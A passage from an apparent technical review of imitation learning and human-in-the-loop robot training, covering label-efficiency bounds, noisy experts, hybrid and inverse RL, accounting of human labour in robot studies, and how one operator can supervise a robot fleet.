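2. Run an episode in which, at each step, a policy drawn according to the weights chooses the action.
3. Pick one step of the episode at random and ask the expert what they would have done there.
4. Multiply each policy's weight by the probability it gave to the expert's answer, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
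5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N questions have been asked. To use the result, pick one of the N weighted mixtures at random for each episode.

The expert's own policy gives every answer a probability of 1. The product of the probabilities that the mixtures gave to the expert's answers therefore cannot fall below 1/B, the expert's starting weight. This limits the total logarithmic loss to log B, however many questions the learner asks. The average chance of disagreeing with the expert at a random step is then at most about log B / N. There are H steps in an episode, and each disagreement costs at most μ, so

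J(expert) − J(STAGGER) ≤ μ H log B / N,

leaving out a small term for the chance that the bound fails.

For the same money, a person could demonstrate CN steps, or CN/H whole episodes. Putting that number into the bound for cloning gives

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ R H log B / (C N).

The two guarantees are equal when C = R/μ. If an agent can earn R = 1,000 points in an episode and lose at most μ = 10 from a single mistake, they are equal at C = 100. When C is below 100, STAGGER has the better guarantee.

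Suppose also that H = 1,000, log B = 100, and the learner must come within 50 points of the expert. Cloning then needs 2,000 demonstrations, or two million steps, while STAGGER needs 20,000 labels. If a label costs as much as ten demonstrated steps, STAGGER costs a tenth as much as cloning. If a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, μ is also 1,000 and the break-even ratio is 1, so paying extra for labels on request has no benefit under these bounds. The theorems about asking a mentor address such irreversible mistakes under different assumptions.

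These figures compare guarantees, so actual savings could be larger or smaller. Li and Zhang do not establish the minimum number of labels needed in general. They also don't count the time the learner spends practicing. Asking 20,000 questions takes 20,000 episodes, which could take a robot up to 46 days at five steps a second. A robot could ask several questions per episode, but the answers would then arrive in batches, so the learner could not use each one to choose the next situation.

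### Starting from demonstrations

WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, uses both kinds of data. It discards every policy that disagrees with any of the demonstrations, then runs STAGGER on those that remain. With n demonstrations and N questions, the loss is at most of the order of

min( R log B̃ / n, μ H log B_left / N ).

B_left is the number of policies that remain after the demonstrations. If log B is 100 and log B_left is 20, the second part of the bound requires only a fifth as many questions. B̃ is the number of policies one could build by choosing a candidate separately for each step. When all steps share one network, log B̃ can be as large as H log B, which makes the first part of the bound up to H times weaker than the guarantee for cloning. Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this gap.

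Because the bound takes the smaller of two terms, it mainly guarantees that mixing does little harm. To show that mixing can do much better than either source alone, Li and Zhang construct a task with four kinds of state:

- On the edge of a cliff, the expert's action usually keeps the agent on the edge, where it should be. Any other action sends it over.
- At the bottom of the cliff, nothing helps.
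- On a safe slope, which the expert occasionally drifts onto, the right action leads back to the edge. Any other action leads to a rest area.
- In the rest area, an agent that doesn't know the way out stays until the episode ends.

The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. A cloned policy can avoid getting stuck there only by learning the right action for nearly every part of the slope, which takes many demonstrations. STAGGER's early policies keep falling off the cliff, so it learns to avoid the edge slowly, one fall at a time. WARM-STAGGER learns to avoid the edge from demonstrations, then wanders off the slope into the rest area and queries the expert for how to get out.

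For a task with S states and H steps, Li and Zhang prove that WARM-STAGGER can match the expert exactly at a cost of about S + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cloning can still do badly after demonstrations costing about HS, and STAGGER can still do badly after questions costing about HSC. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and C = 10, the three costs are roughly 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

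Another simulation had 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states. Cloning still performed poorly when its data covered 80% of the slope. WARM-STAGGER clearly beat both alternatives when it started with 800 demonstrated steps. With only 200 demonstrated steps, it first had to explore the edge, much as STAGGER does.

### Tests on simulated bodies

Li and Zhang compared the methods on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a hopper, an ant, a half-cheetah and a two-legged walker learn to move. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the expert was a trained network. STAGGER often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the two easier tasks, the hopper and the ant. Li and Zhang suggest that, on the walker, questions could still be worthwhile even if each took three times as much effort as a demonstrated step.

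They then gave every method the same budget, equivalent to 400 demonstrated steps for the hopper and ant and 1,200 for the other two tasks. WARM-STAGGER used an eighth, a quarter or a half of it for demonstrations. At C = 1, it did about as well as STAGGER, and slightly better on the ant. At C = 2, it did better than both alternatives on all four tasks if the share of demonstrations was well chosen, but a user would have to choose that share without seeing the results.

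These budgets are very small, since 1,200 steps is little more than one episode. The cloned policy learned from consecutive steps of a demonstration, which tend to be alike, while each of STAGGER's labels came from a different episode. Some of STAGGER's advantage may therefore come from more varied data rather than from asking about the learner's own mistakes. The expert network also answered instantly and consistently. Li and Zhang chose the values of C without measuring how much effort such answers would take a person.

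The theorems also assume a fixed set of possible actions, whereas robot arms move continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that if the system is unstable, no method that learns without interaction can avoid exponential growth in error. But cloning can avoid compounding error if the expert's data is sufficiently spread out. The result that cloning is as good as any interactive method therefore doesn't carry over directly to robot arms.

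### Experts that vary, make mistakes or are too complex to copy

So far, the expert has been perfectly consistent. If the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same situation, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning becomes, at worst, R √(log B / n), plus smaller terms. In the example with R = 1,000 and log B = 100, getting within 50 points takes 40,000 demonstrations instead of 2,000. Their matching lower bound also applies to interactive methods, so letting the agent ask the expert questions doesn't avoid this increase in general.

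Questions can help much more if the variation consists of mistakes that the learner shouldn't copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise acts at random according to some noise distribution. The aim is to match the expert without the noise. In the worst case, learning from demonstrations alone requires a number that grows as

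(1 − η)^−(H+2).

With 5% noise, this factor is about 190 for a 100-step task and five million for a 300-step task, because few demonstrations reach the later steps without a mistake, so they rarely show what to do there. A learner that controls the episode itself can reach those situations and ask the expert, who still gives the right answer most of the time. The number of episodes then grows only with H².

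This proof assumes the learner knows how the noise works. A separate guarantee covers learners that don't, but it requires a consistent underlying expert and limited noise that is spread over many actions. In one experiment, a small language model had to add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. When the teacher had a 20% chance of error at each token, Sriraman and colleagues' method reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and the standard interactive methods had learned nothing after more than a million queries. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

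The other main assumption is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If its best available policy makes mistakes at some rate per step, the classical quadratic growth can return, and extra demonstrations won't remove that error. In such cases, it may be enough to learn which actions are good. In *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) gives the example of an expert steering through a forest, sometimes passing a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that copies the average action drives into the tree, and DAgger's corrections don't help because they also average out. A method that only requires the learner to swerve in either direction avoids the tree.

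Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn this idea into a general algorithm, OVI. It needs a set of candidate value functions that includes the expert's, meaning the function that gives the expected future reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. OVI learns the policy one step of the episode at a time:

1. Run the policy learned so far up to the current step, and ask the expert what to do there. Repeat this many times.
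2. Find the candidate value function under which the expert's answers look most superior to the learner's choices.
3. Make the learner more likely to choose actions to which this function gives a high value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then move on to the next step of the episode.

The learner never sees a reward. But the expert's real value function is one of the candidate value functions, so if no candidate shows a large gap between the learner and the expert, the true gap must also be small. The table shows when, in general, the number of expert labels can stay manageable even if there are very many possible situations.

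| What the learner can represent | From demonstrations alone | With questions about its own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

Viano and colleagues tested this on four simulated control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network was equally wide, but got worse as it shrank. OVI did best overall and still performed well with a network only two units wide. But the number of questions in OVI's basic guarantee grows with the fifth power of the episode length, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for a long robot task.

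### When the learner can also practise

When the learner also observes rewards, the question is how much practice the demonstrations save. *Hybrid RL* (2022) analyses Hy-Q, a form of Q-learning that pools earlier data with the learner's own steps, much as RLPD does. After each round of practice, Hy-Q refits its value estimates to the whole pool, working backwards from the last step of the episode.

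*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a guarantee that after M rounds on a task of H steps, the average policy falls short of the expert by at most the order of H²/√M. The guarantee requires an environment with a suitably simple structure and a learner whose set of value functions can represent the result of every update. For a 100-step task and a shortfall of five points, the formula gives four million rounds, ignoring constants. The learner doesn't need to explore everything, because it only has to compete with behaviour that the data covers. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) studies whether combining earlier data with practice also needs less data than either alone, in problems small enough to list every situation.

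Inverse reinforcement learning applies when the learner can practise but sees no reward. It alternates between finding a reward under which the expert outperforms the learner and training the learner on that reward. When the expert no longer clearly outperforms the learner under any candidate reward, the learner must be about as good as the expert. The training takes the most work, as it may require a new search for the best policy every time.

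*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shortens the search by starting the learner in situations from the demonstrations. This is easy in most simulators, but it is unclear how to do it with a real robot. Ren and colleagues prove that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over all the rewards it encounters, rather than find the best policy for each one, so it can use a hybrid method such as Hy-Q. A second version, HyPER, learns a model of the environment and restarts from expert situations inside that model.

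On simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations, both versions reached the expert's level with less practice than earlier methods. In a large maze where the earlier interactive methods never earned any reward, HyPER did better than cloning. It reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the practice needed by a version of the first method that could restart in the real environment. Swamy reports that HyPER did worse on the walking tasks with only five demonstrations, probably because it had too little data to learn a good model.

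These results show savings in practice, not in expert labels. Inferring a reward can also save demonstrations, but only if the reward is much simpler than the policy. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the number of demonstrations then depends on the complexity of the possible rewards instead of the possible policies. With a consistent expert and an allowed shortfall of ε, the number of demonstrations is proportional to 1/ε for cloning and, if the environment is random, to 1/ε² for the reward-based method. For a 5% shortfall these factors are 20 and 400, so the set of rewards would have to be about 20 times simpler than the set of policies, measured like log B, for inferring the reward to take fewer demonstrations.

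## How much human work does mixing save in practice?

The theorems count labels and demonstrations, but someone who runs a robot pays for people's time. People demonstrate the task, correct the robot, watch it, label outcomes, reset the scene after each attempt, and build an environment where it can practise. Most studies report the time spent on only one or two of these six kinds of work. The 2018 Atari study found that demonstrations halved the human time needed, but a game resets itself and cannot damage anything, so several of these kinds of work took no time. *Physical AI* recommends measuring how much a system's ability improves per hour of human or robot time, which requires counting all six.

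### One task, entry by entry

Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, published enough figures to fill in most of the entries. Their method uses the fact that many hard tasks are easy in reverse. Pulling a disk off a rod, for example, is much easier than fitting it on:

1. An operator demonstrates the removal 50 times. Software reverses the recordings and works out which movements would follow the same path backwards.
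2. Behaviour cloning produces one policy for removal and, from the reversed recordings, another for insertion.
3. The robot alternates between the two. Each successful removal resets the scene for the next insertion and provides another recording to reverse.
4. Software cuts pauses from the new recordings and speeds up slow stretches. A critic trained on the robot's insertion attempts, including the failures, then removes the stretches that make the least progress.
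5. The insertion policy trains on the original and new recordings, and the robot practises again.

The table gives the human time for the disk task in seconds. The alternative was to demonstrate the insertion itself 50 times and clone those demonstrations.

| Entry | Demonstrating insertion | Demonstrating removal, then practising |
|---|---|---|
| Recording 50 demonstrations | 2,077 | 976 |
| Restoring the scene after failed resets | 0 | 21 |
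| Operator time as reported | 2,077 | 997 |
| Watching the robot practise, if someone has to | 0 | 2,472 |
| Total with watching | 2,077 | 3,469 |

By the reported count, the method halves the work, but if someone has to watch the robot, it increases the work by two thirds. Across all four real tasks, reported operator time fell by 57%, from 9,909 to 4,241 seconds. Including the time spent watching would raise the total to 11,017 seconds, and the method would still save time only on the task with a brush.

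Whether someone has to watch depends on the setup. When a reset failed, the arm returned home and waited, so an operator could in principle do other work until that happened. But about a fifth of resets failed on the disk task, which would mean 12 failures in the 60 practice cycles and less than two seconds for each recovery. That is hardly enough time to notice the problem and walk over, so the operator was probably already standing by the arm.

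The count of human work is also incomplete on both sides. The demonstration times cover only active recording, not the time spent putting the parts back between recordings. Training also requires a judgement of whether each insertion and removal succeeded, and nobody timed these roughly 120 judgements.

The final policy inserted the disk in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for the policy cloned from insertions. Across the four tasks, the two methods succeeded in 56 and 45 of 80 attempts, respectively. The method did somewhat better with less demonstration time, but it also had practice that the cloned policy lacked. It works only when the reverse path is a useful guide. When Qiao and colleagues wrapped tape around the rod to tighten the fit, success stayed at 60 to 70% up to six layers, then fell to 30% with seven and zero with eight.

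### The 2024 negative result

The simplest way to replace human work is to let a robot practise, keep its successful attempts, and train on them as if they were demonstrations. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues tested this in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), with more than 10,000 evaluations on real robots and over 100 hours of autonomous collection. They found problems with both the preparation and the results.

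They wanted a useful household task and started with laundry. Folding varied clothes would have needed too many demonstrations before the robot succeeded at all, so they narrowed the task to folding one sock. After 250 demonstrations, the policy succeeded about 30% of the time.

The robot then needed a way to recognise its own successes. Rules based on the sock's shape and area were wrong about 20% of the time. The team labelled about 700 attempts by hand and trained a classifier, which was still wrong about 15% of the time. Some errors were hard to avoid, since a sock folded twice in a Z shape looks much like one folded once to a camera that cannot measure depth. A 15% error rate is a serious problem when most attempts fail. If 30 out of 100 attempts succeeded, a classifier with that error rate would accept about 26 of the successes and 10 or 11 of the failures, so nearly 30% of the new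 "demonstrations" would be failures. Using a stiffer, shorter sock and a table with more friction did not solve the problem.

The team switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where checking the colour of a few pixels was enough to detect success. The success rate of an unchanged policy fell markedly over several hundred attempts in a day, then recovered after the mitt was left unused for a few hours. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that handling gradually deformed the mitt. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so they had to tie it to the robot with string. Even a 1% failure rate for resets means that someone has to watch the scene.

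They ended up using rigid objects: a roll of tape to hang on a hook and a plastic nut to fit on a peg. They added five simulated tasks, in which the simulator handles resets and detects success. The table gives success rates for these seven tasks, with the number of demonstrations in brackets. The two middle columns show the results when a smaller or a larger batch of the robot's own successes is added to the first set of demonstrations.

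| Task | Few demonstrations | Plus some robot successes | Plus more robot successes | More demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang tape (real) | 44% (20) | 55% | 46% | 80% (50) |
| Fit nut on peg (real) | 44% (50) | 58% | 64% | 53% (100) |
| Square nut | 15.5% (10) | 22% | 16% | 44.5% (50) |
| Soup in basket | 16.5% (2) | 33.5% | 45.5% | 54.5% (5) |
| Book in caddy | 40.5% (2) | 30.5% | 33% | 51.5% (5) |
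| Stack bowls | 50.5% (2) | 59.5% | 54% | 83% (5) |
| Mug on plate | 58% (2) | 80% | 82.5% | 79% (5) |
| Average | 38.4% | 48.4% | 48.7% | 63.6% |

The robot's own successes added 10 percentage points on average, and a larger batch of them added almost nothing more. A few extra demonstrations added 25 points. For the tape, the larger batch was 320 successes, which would take the robot about 730 attempts at a 44% success rate. Thirty more demonstrations helped far more and would take 20 minutes at 40 seconds each.

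The robot's own data sometimes did better than extra demonstrations, slightly with the mug and by more with the real nut, although 100 trials per policy are too few to settle an 11-point difference. Repeating the cycle also helped in one case. On the soup task, starting from two demonstrations, the robot raised its success rate from 16.5% to 78% over three rounds of practice, compared with 54.5% from five demonstrations alone. On both real tasks, however, a second round erased much or all of the first round's gain. With the square nut and 50 demonstrations, four rounds lowered success from 44.5% to 35%. The robot still moved the nut nearly every time but inserted it less often, perhaps because small changes in its movements matter most at the peg.

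Mirchandani and colleagues tried several ways to get more from the practice data. Changing the ratio of human to robot data made almost no difference, and favouring unfamiliar situations had inconsistent effects. Adding failed attempts through a reinforcement-learning method worked no better than copying successes. New human demonstrations, however, were more useful when they began from positions where the robot had failed, which fits the results for EARLY, the method that picks its own starting points. The robot's successes also helped when they came from conditions the demonstrations had not covered, though someone has to change the conditions. Fifty successes with a different roll of tape raised the success rate with that roll from 27% to 51%.

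### Savings reported since

Later studies report much larger savings, each with a different part of the ledger filled in.

The most complete count of human attention comes from Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They trained a wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor among obstacles and people, using camera and depth images, and trained both that robot and a four-legged one to follow a person. An operator supervised from the first step and took over when necessary. Their method, PVP4Real, trains a critic with targets of +1 for the operator's actions and −1 for the actions the operator overrode. Reward-free Q-learning then spreads these values to the steps where nobody intervened, and a cloning term pulls the policy towards the operator's actions.

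Training PVP4Real took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes, and finished within 15 minutes including equipment delays. The operator supervised every step, so the seven minutes include both watching and correcting. The method needs no outcome labels. A policy cloned from about the same number of human-controlled steps drove straight down an empty corridor in 25% of attempts, while PVP4Real succeeded in all of them. With people walking around, the cloned policy succeeded in 45% of attempts and PVP4Real in 90%. Each test had 20 attempts.

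The seven minutes exclude the time people spent walking in front of the robots, setting up obstacles, and setting up the control interface. Even if this work doubled or tripled the total, the total would still be small. But the tasks suit the method, because a driving robot has only two numbers to control and usually doesn't need anyone to put objects back.

AutoSERL, the method by Liu and colleagues that learned the plug task from one demonstration, removes the operator from the controls. It computes takeovers from the recorded path:

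1. A window slides along the path as the attempt proceeds. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, software steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards.
2. If the arm stops making progress near the socket, software moves it to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration where contact begins.
3. Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten takeovers, the help stops permanently.

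The last rule matters for the same reason as fading out an expert. Without it, success at opening a drawer peaked and then declined.

On each of six tasks, AutoSERL needed 8 to 45 minutes of training to succeed in all 50 test attempts. HIL-SERL, with an operator and 20 demonstrations, was faster on one task, equal on two and slower on three. Total training time over the six tasks was 154 minutes for AutoSERL and 237 for HIL-SERL.

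Liu and colleagues don't report operator minutes, but they describe the rewards as manually annotated, so a person still judged the attempts. Someone also chose two recovery points for each task by replaying the demonstration on the robot. If an operator had to be present throughout training under both methods, mixing would save about a third of the operator's time rather than nearly all of it. The main comparison kept each object's starting position fixed, which makes a single recorded path unusually informative.

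Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, measured correction time precisely, but only in simulation. A robot arm had to fit a window panel into an opening with 2 mm to spare on each side. The policy chose one second of movement at a time, and the robot collected data for a period before its networks were first updated. After 50 demonstrations and three hours of practice, it succeeded in all 100 test attempts in both versions of the task. The operator had control for 12 minutes when the panel started on a rack and 15 minutes when it started at a random position on the ground. With HIL-SERL, the operator had control for 20 and 26 minutes respectively, and the robot succeeded in 92% and 82% of attempts.

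Jin and colleagues call the 12 to 15 minutes "cumulative installer supervision", but the figure covers only time at the controls. The operator also had to watch for jammed panels. In the easier version, takeovers had nearly stopped after half an hour, so the operator needed to watch for somewhere between 30 minutes and the full three hours. The 50 demonstrations, at up to a minute each, could add up to 50 minutes. The simulator supplied resets and exact outcome labels without human work. The study had one operator and reported one training session per method, so the differences between methods could partly reflect how that person worked in each session.

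| Entry | Peng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | None beforehand | One, not timed | Timed | 50, not timed |
| Correction | Within the 7 minutes | Automated | None | 12 and 15 minutes |
| Watching | Within the 7 minutes | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Outcome labels | None needed for training | Manual, not timed | Needed, not timed | Free in simulation |
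| Resets | Not counted | Not counted | Failed ones only | Free in simulation |
| Building the environment | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

### Why the results differ

A robot that copies its own successes mostly sees more of what it can already do. The later methods all add something else, such as an operator's corrections, a recorded path to return to, or reversed removals. Qiao and colleagues compared reversed removals with the robot's own successful insertions and placements on four simulated tasks. Average success was 96.3% with reversed removals and 16.3% with the robot's own successes. In the stacking task, the first policy never succeeded, so the robot had no successes to copy, but it could learn from unstacking right away.

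In the window study, practice alone added about as little as it did in 2024, but a small amount of human control made practice much more useful. On the harder version, the policy scored 75% after training on demonstrations alone and 76% after three hours of practice without an operator. With 15 minutes of takeovers during practice, it scored 100%. On the easier version, the figures were 78%, 87% and 100%. These results come from single training runs, but the 24-point gap on the harder version is too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts.

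Failures can also help, depending on how training uses them. In the 2024 experiments, a critic trained on a fixed set of successes and failures gave no advantage, possibly because there were too few examples to learn from images. In AutoSERL and the window study, the critic keeps learning while the robot practises. If the critic rates a bad movement too highly, the robot tries it and fails, and the data from that failure corrects the estimate.

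Differences in the tasks and rewards also favour the later results. Mirchandani and colleagues varied where the objects started, while Liu and colleagues mostly did not. A simulator that measures the panel's position to within a fraction of a millimetre gives a much more reliable reward than a classifier that misclassifies one sock in seven. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed judgements on a building site could make training less efficient.

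Pretraining may be another reason why the results differ. Mirchandani and colleagues trained every policy from scratch and left large pretrained models to future work. RECAP started from such a model, and its gains from practice and corrections were much larger. A pretrained policy is more likely to try something sensible in an unfamiliar situation, so its successes can include more new behavior. However, Amin and colleagues did not compare the same practice with and without pretraining. A full count of human work would also include the demonstrations used for pretraining, although the same demonstrations can serve many tasks.

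Nobody measured the work of building the environment, and it could outweigh the other work. The reported saving on the disk task was 18 minutes. If a reset routine and a success detector took one eight-hour day to build, they would have to serve about 27 such tasks to save as much time as they took to build. *Physical AI* concludes from the 2024 study that autonomous collection moves some of the labour from steering the robot to preparing and checking its surroundings.

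AI agents have begun to do some of this preparation. *Physical AI* describes an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that turned video of a robot's workspace into a simulation and developed control programs in it. The programs worked in simulation for 10 of 18 tasks, and for 8 of those they also worked on the real robots. On a harder benchmark, where agents must rebuild both a scene and the behaviour shown in a video, the best agent succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help.

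## Does the mixture scale to large robot fleets?

Most of the savings so far came from one robot with a person nearby. A company that wants more practice data can buy more robots that all run the same policy and share what they learn, but finding an attentive expert for each one is much harder. On some difficult tasks, learning from corrections stopped improving at between 4 and 16 robots, while learning from the fleet's own successes kept improving up to 96. People still had to judge and reset every attempt in the larger fleet, though, so that work kept growing with the number of robots.

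### How many robots can one operator help?

Suppose each robot needs a person's help for a share p of its time. With N robots and M operators, the average load on each operator is

load = N p / M.

In the Q-OIL study of real takeovers, people controlled the arm for about 20% of steps, so five such robots would fully occupy one operator. If each robot needed help only 5% of the time, one operator could supervise at most 20.

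This limit is too optimistic because robots need help at uneven intervals. The operator can't save idle time for later, so when three robots get stuck at once, two of them stand idle. As the operator gets busier, a new request is more likely to have to wait, and there are fewer quiet periods for clearing the queue.

Queueing theory gives the size of this effect. Let w be the average time a robot works before it needs help, h the average length of an intervention, and Q(N) the average number of robots waiting or receiving help in a fleet of N. A robot that asks for help finds, on average, the queue that the other N − 1 robots would form by themselves. For a single operator, if both times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), this gives

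wait(N) = h × Q(N−1),

Q(N) = N × (wait(N) + h) / (w + wait(N) + h),

starting from Q(0) = 0. The table shows the result when a robot works for 19 minutes on average and then needs help for one minute, so that p is 5%.

| Robots | Load | Average wait for help | Robot time lost to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 14 seconds | 1% |
| 10 | 50% | 41 seconds | 3% |
| 15 | 75% | 91 seconds | 7% |
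| 20 | 100% | 3.1 minutes | 13% |
| 30 | 150% | 10.1 minutes | 34% |

Going from 10 to 15 robots more than doubles the wait, although the operator still seems to be free a quarter of the time. A 91-second wait may also be too long for the help to be useful. A robot about to drop a glass needs a correction within a second or two, and if help comes later than that, the robot needs a reset instead.

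Switching between robots adds to the operator's load. If the operator takes 30 seconds to work out what each robot is doing, every intervention lasts 90 seconds instead of 60, and the load from 15 robots rises from 75% to about 110%. ThriftyDAgger's burden formula includes this switching time as L.

### Deciding which robot gets help

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, gave this problem its first formal treatment. Companies such as Amazon and Waymo already employed remote operators to help robots that got stuck, but most research on learning from corrections assumed one robot and one person. In the new model, N robots share a policy, and a much smaller number of people, M, can each help one robot at a time. Some mistakes, such as falling over, stop a robot until a person resets it. The aim is to maximise the expected return on human effort:

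ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

At every step, software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free person to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. Each intervention has a minimum length so that people don't constantly switch between robots. The team's own rule puts robots that have stopped and need a reset first, then those whose networks predict different actions, then those likely to fail soon. At the start of training, however, it leaves stopped robots idle. While the policy is poor, a reset robot will soon fail again, so people's time is better spent on corrections.

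Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors on two walking tasks and one in which a robot hand manipulates a cube. With their rule, the robots completed more tasks throughout training than with the alternatives, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. In the cube task, the rule also led to more resets, probably because robots that returned to work quickly had more chances to drop the cube again.

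The simulated supervisors were trained policies that could move between robots instantly and always had up-to-date information about each one. When two people supervised four real arms pushing blocks, the rule's advantage was small. One likely reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good pushes, so the robot can be uncertain about which to copy even when it needs no help.

### One policy for the whole fleet

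A fleet also needs a way to pass on what each robot learns. In *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), robots upload each finished episode to a central learner, which continuously trains one vision-language-action model for all of them. The updated model usually reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and they switch to it between episodes. Every task gets an equal share of the training data. Within each task, between 20% and 80% of the data comes from the fleet's recent experience, and the rest comes from earlier demonstrations. The share of recent experience is larger when the model predicts that experience poorly.

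SOP works with different learning methods. Pan and colleagues tested it with HG-DAgger and RECAP on folding cloth, assembling boxes and restocking shelves. Adding SOP often at least doubled a method's success rate. The time needed to reach a given level of performance fell almost in proportion to the number of robots.

Adding robots saves calendar time but not necessarily human work. If twice as many robots reach the target in half the time, the total robot-hours are the same. If each robot also needs help for the same share of the time, operators spend the same total hours on corrections, but twice as many of them have to be available at once.

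*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to get more from attempts that nobody corrected. As in the plug task, robots earn a reward only for success. Fleet data is very mixed, so averaging the critic's value estimates can hide a good action. For example, if robots in similar situations took five actions with estimated values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the average would be only 0.3. The method instead learns the distribution of values and uses a high point in it as the value of the situation, so a rare success can still raise that value.

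Training then moves the policy towards a target that gives each action a probability proportional to

π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where π_ref is the earlier policy and λ sets how strongly the critic's estimates count. If the earlier policy was equally likely to choose two movements with values of 0.8 and 0.6, and λ is 0.1, the better movement gets a probability of 88%.

Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for eight tasks using 16 two-armed robots. It reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. The gains were largest on tasks that take three to five minutes, such as making tea or cocktails. The training data included human interventions, so the 95% doesn't show what the fleet could have learned without them.

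### Two operators and twelve robots

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026) reduces the load by dividing supervision between two people. A floor operator watches twelve robots, resets their scenes, and presses a key when one is about to fail. A teleoperator at a remote workstation then sees that robot's camera view in a headset and takes control. Learning to teleoperate well can take weeks or months, so the teleoperator does nothing else. The floor operator sees enough attempts to learn which mistakes recur, and can set up scenes that provoke them.

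Since only one person gives corrections, each of the twelve robots can be under human control for at most a twelfth of the time on average. Resets may be the tighter limit. In the final tests, an attempt took about 67 seconds on average across the four tasks. If attempts were as short during data collection, the floor operator would have had to reset each scene in about six seconds to keep all the robots working, so the robots probably spent a lot of time waiting.

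HELP is also designed to learn more from the attempts robots make alone. A successful attempt may include a failed grasp, a pause and a recovery, and a policy that copies the whole recording learns to repeat the mistake. A critic called VLAC-CUT estimates how far the task has progressed at each moment, giving negative values to situations worse than the start. It then cuts the recording into four kinds of segment. Training keeps those where the robot makes progress or recovers, and drops those where it is idle or causes a failure.

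VLAC-CUT still has trouble recognising moments when a robot loses progress on its task. On recordings not used to train it, its average precision for these moments was 39%, while the best alternative scored 22%. A score of 100% would mean that it ranked every such moment above all others. Some harmful segments therefore probably remain in the training data.

Zhai and colleagues tested HELP on four laboratory tasks, with two rounds of training for all but the stirrer. The middle columns compare two policies that started the last round from the same model and used the same number of corrections, 134 to 300 depending on the task.

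| Task | Success before training | Last round, corrections only | Last round, corrections and cut recordings | Completed tasks per hour, before and after HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 60% | 80% | 10 and 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 60% | 90% | 13 and 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 70% | 95% | 14 and 37 |
| Place a beaker on a stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% | 66 and 112 |

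The microplate policy succeeded 45% of the time before its last round. Corrections alone raised that rate by 15 percentage points, and the full method raised it by 45, three times as much. Across seven such comparisons, the gains with the cut recordings were 1.5 to 3.0 times as large for success rate and 1.2 to 3.4 times as large for completed tasks per hour.

These multiples are imprecise. The success rates are all in steps of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per policy, so a single trial could noticeably change some of the multiples. The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained on the same recordings without cuts, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Since both policies relied on the same two operators and twelve robots, the results don't show whether this staffing ratio is better than another.

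### Learning from the fleet's own successes

Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, use corrections early on but do without them in the last stage of training. They call this approach Collective Experience Learning. For each of five tasks, they trained a pretrained vision-language-action model in three stages:

1. The model copies human demonstrations.
2. Several robots practise at once while operators correct them, and the model trains on the corrections, as in HG-DAgger.
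3. The robots practise without corrections, and the model trains on their successful attempts.

Each policy was tested in 120 trials, split equally between two robots that had not collected any of the training data. The results were compared with those of six people, who each controlled a robot in 20 trials per task, and with RECAP, which started training from the same second-stage policy.

| Task | After demonstrations | After corrections | After fleet experience | Robots in the last stage | RECAP | People controlling the robot |
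|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Plug in a charger and put away a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Assemble a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Pack a phone and accessories | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | | 85.8% | 80.7% |

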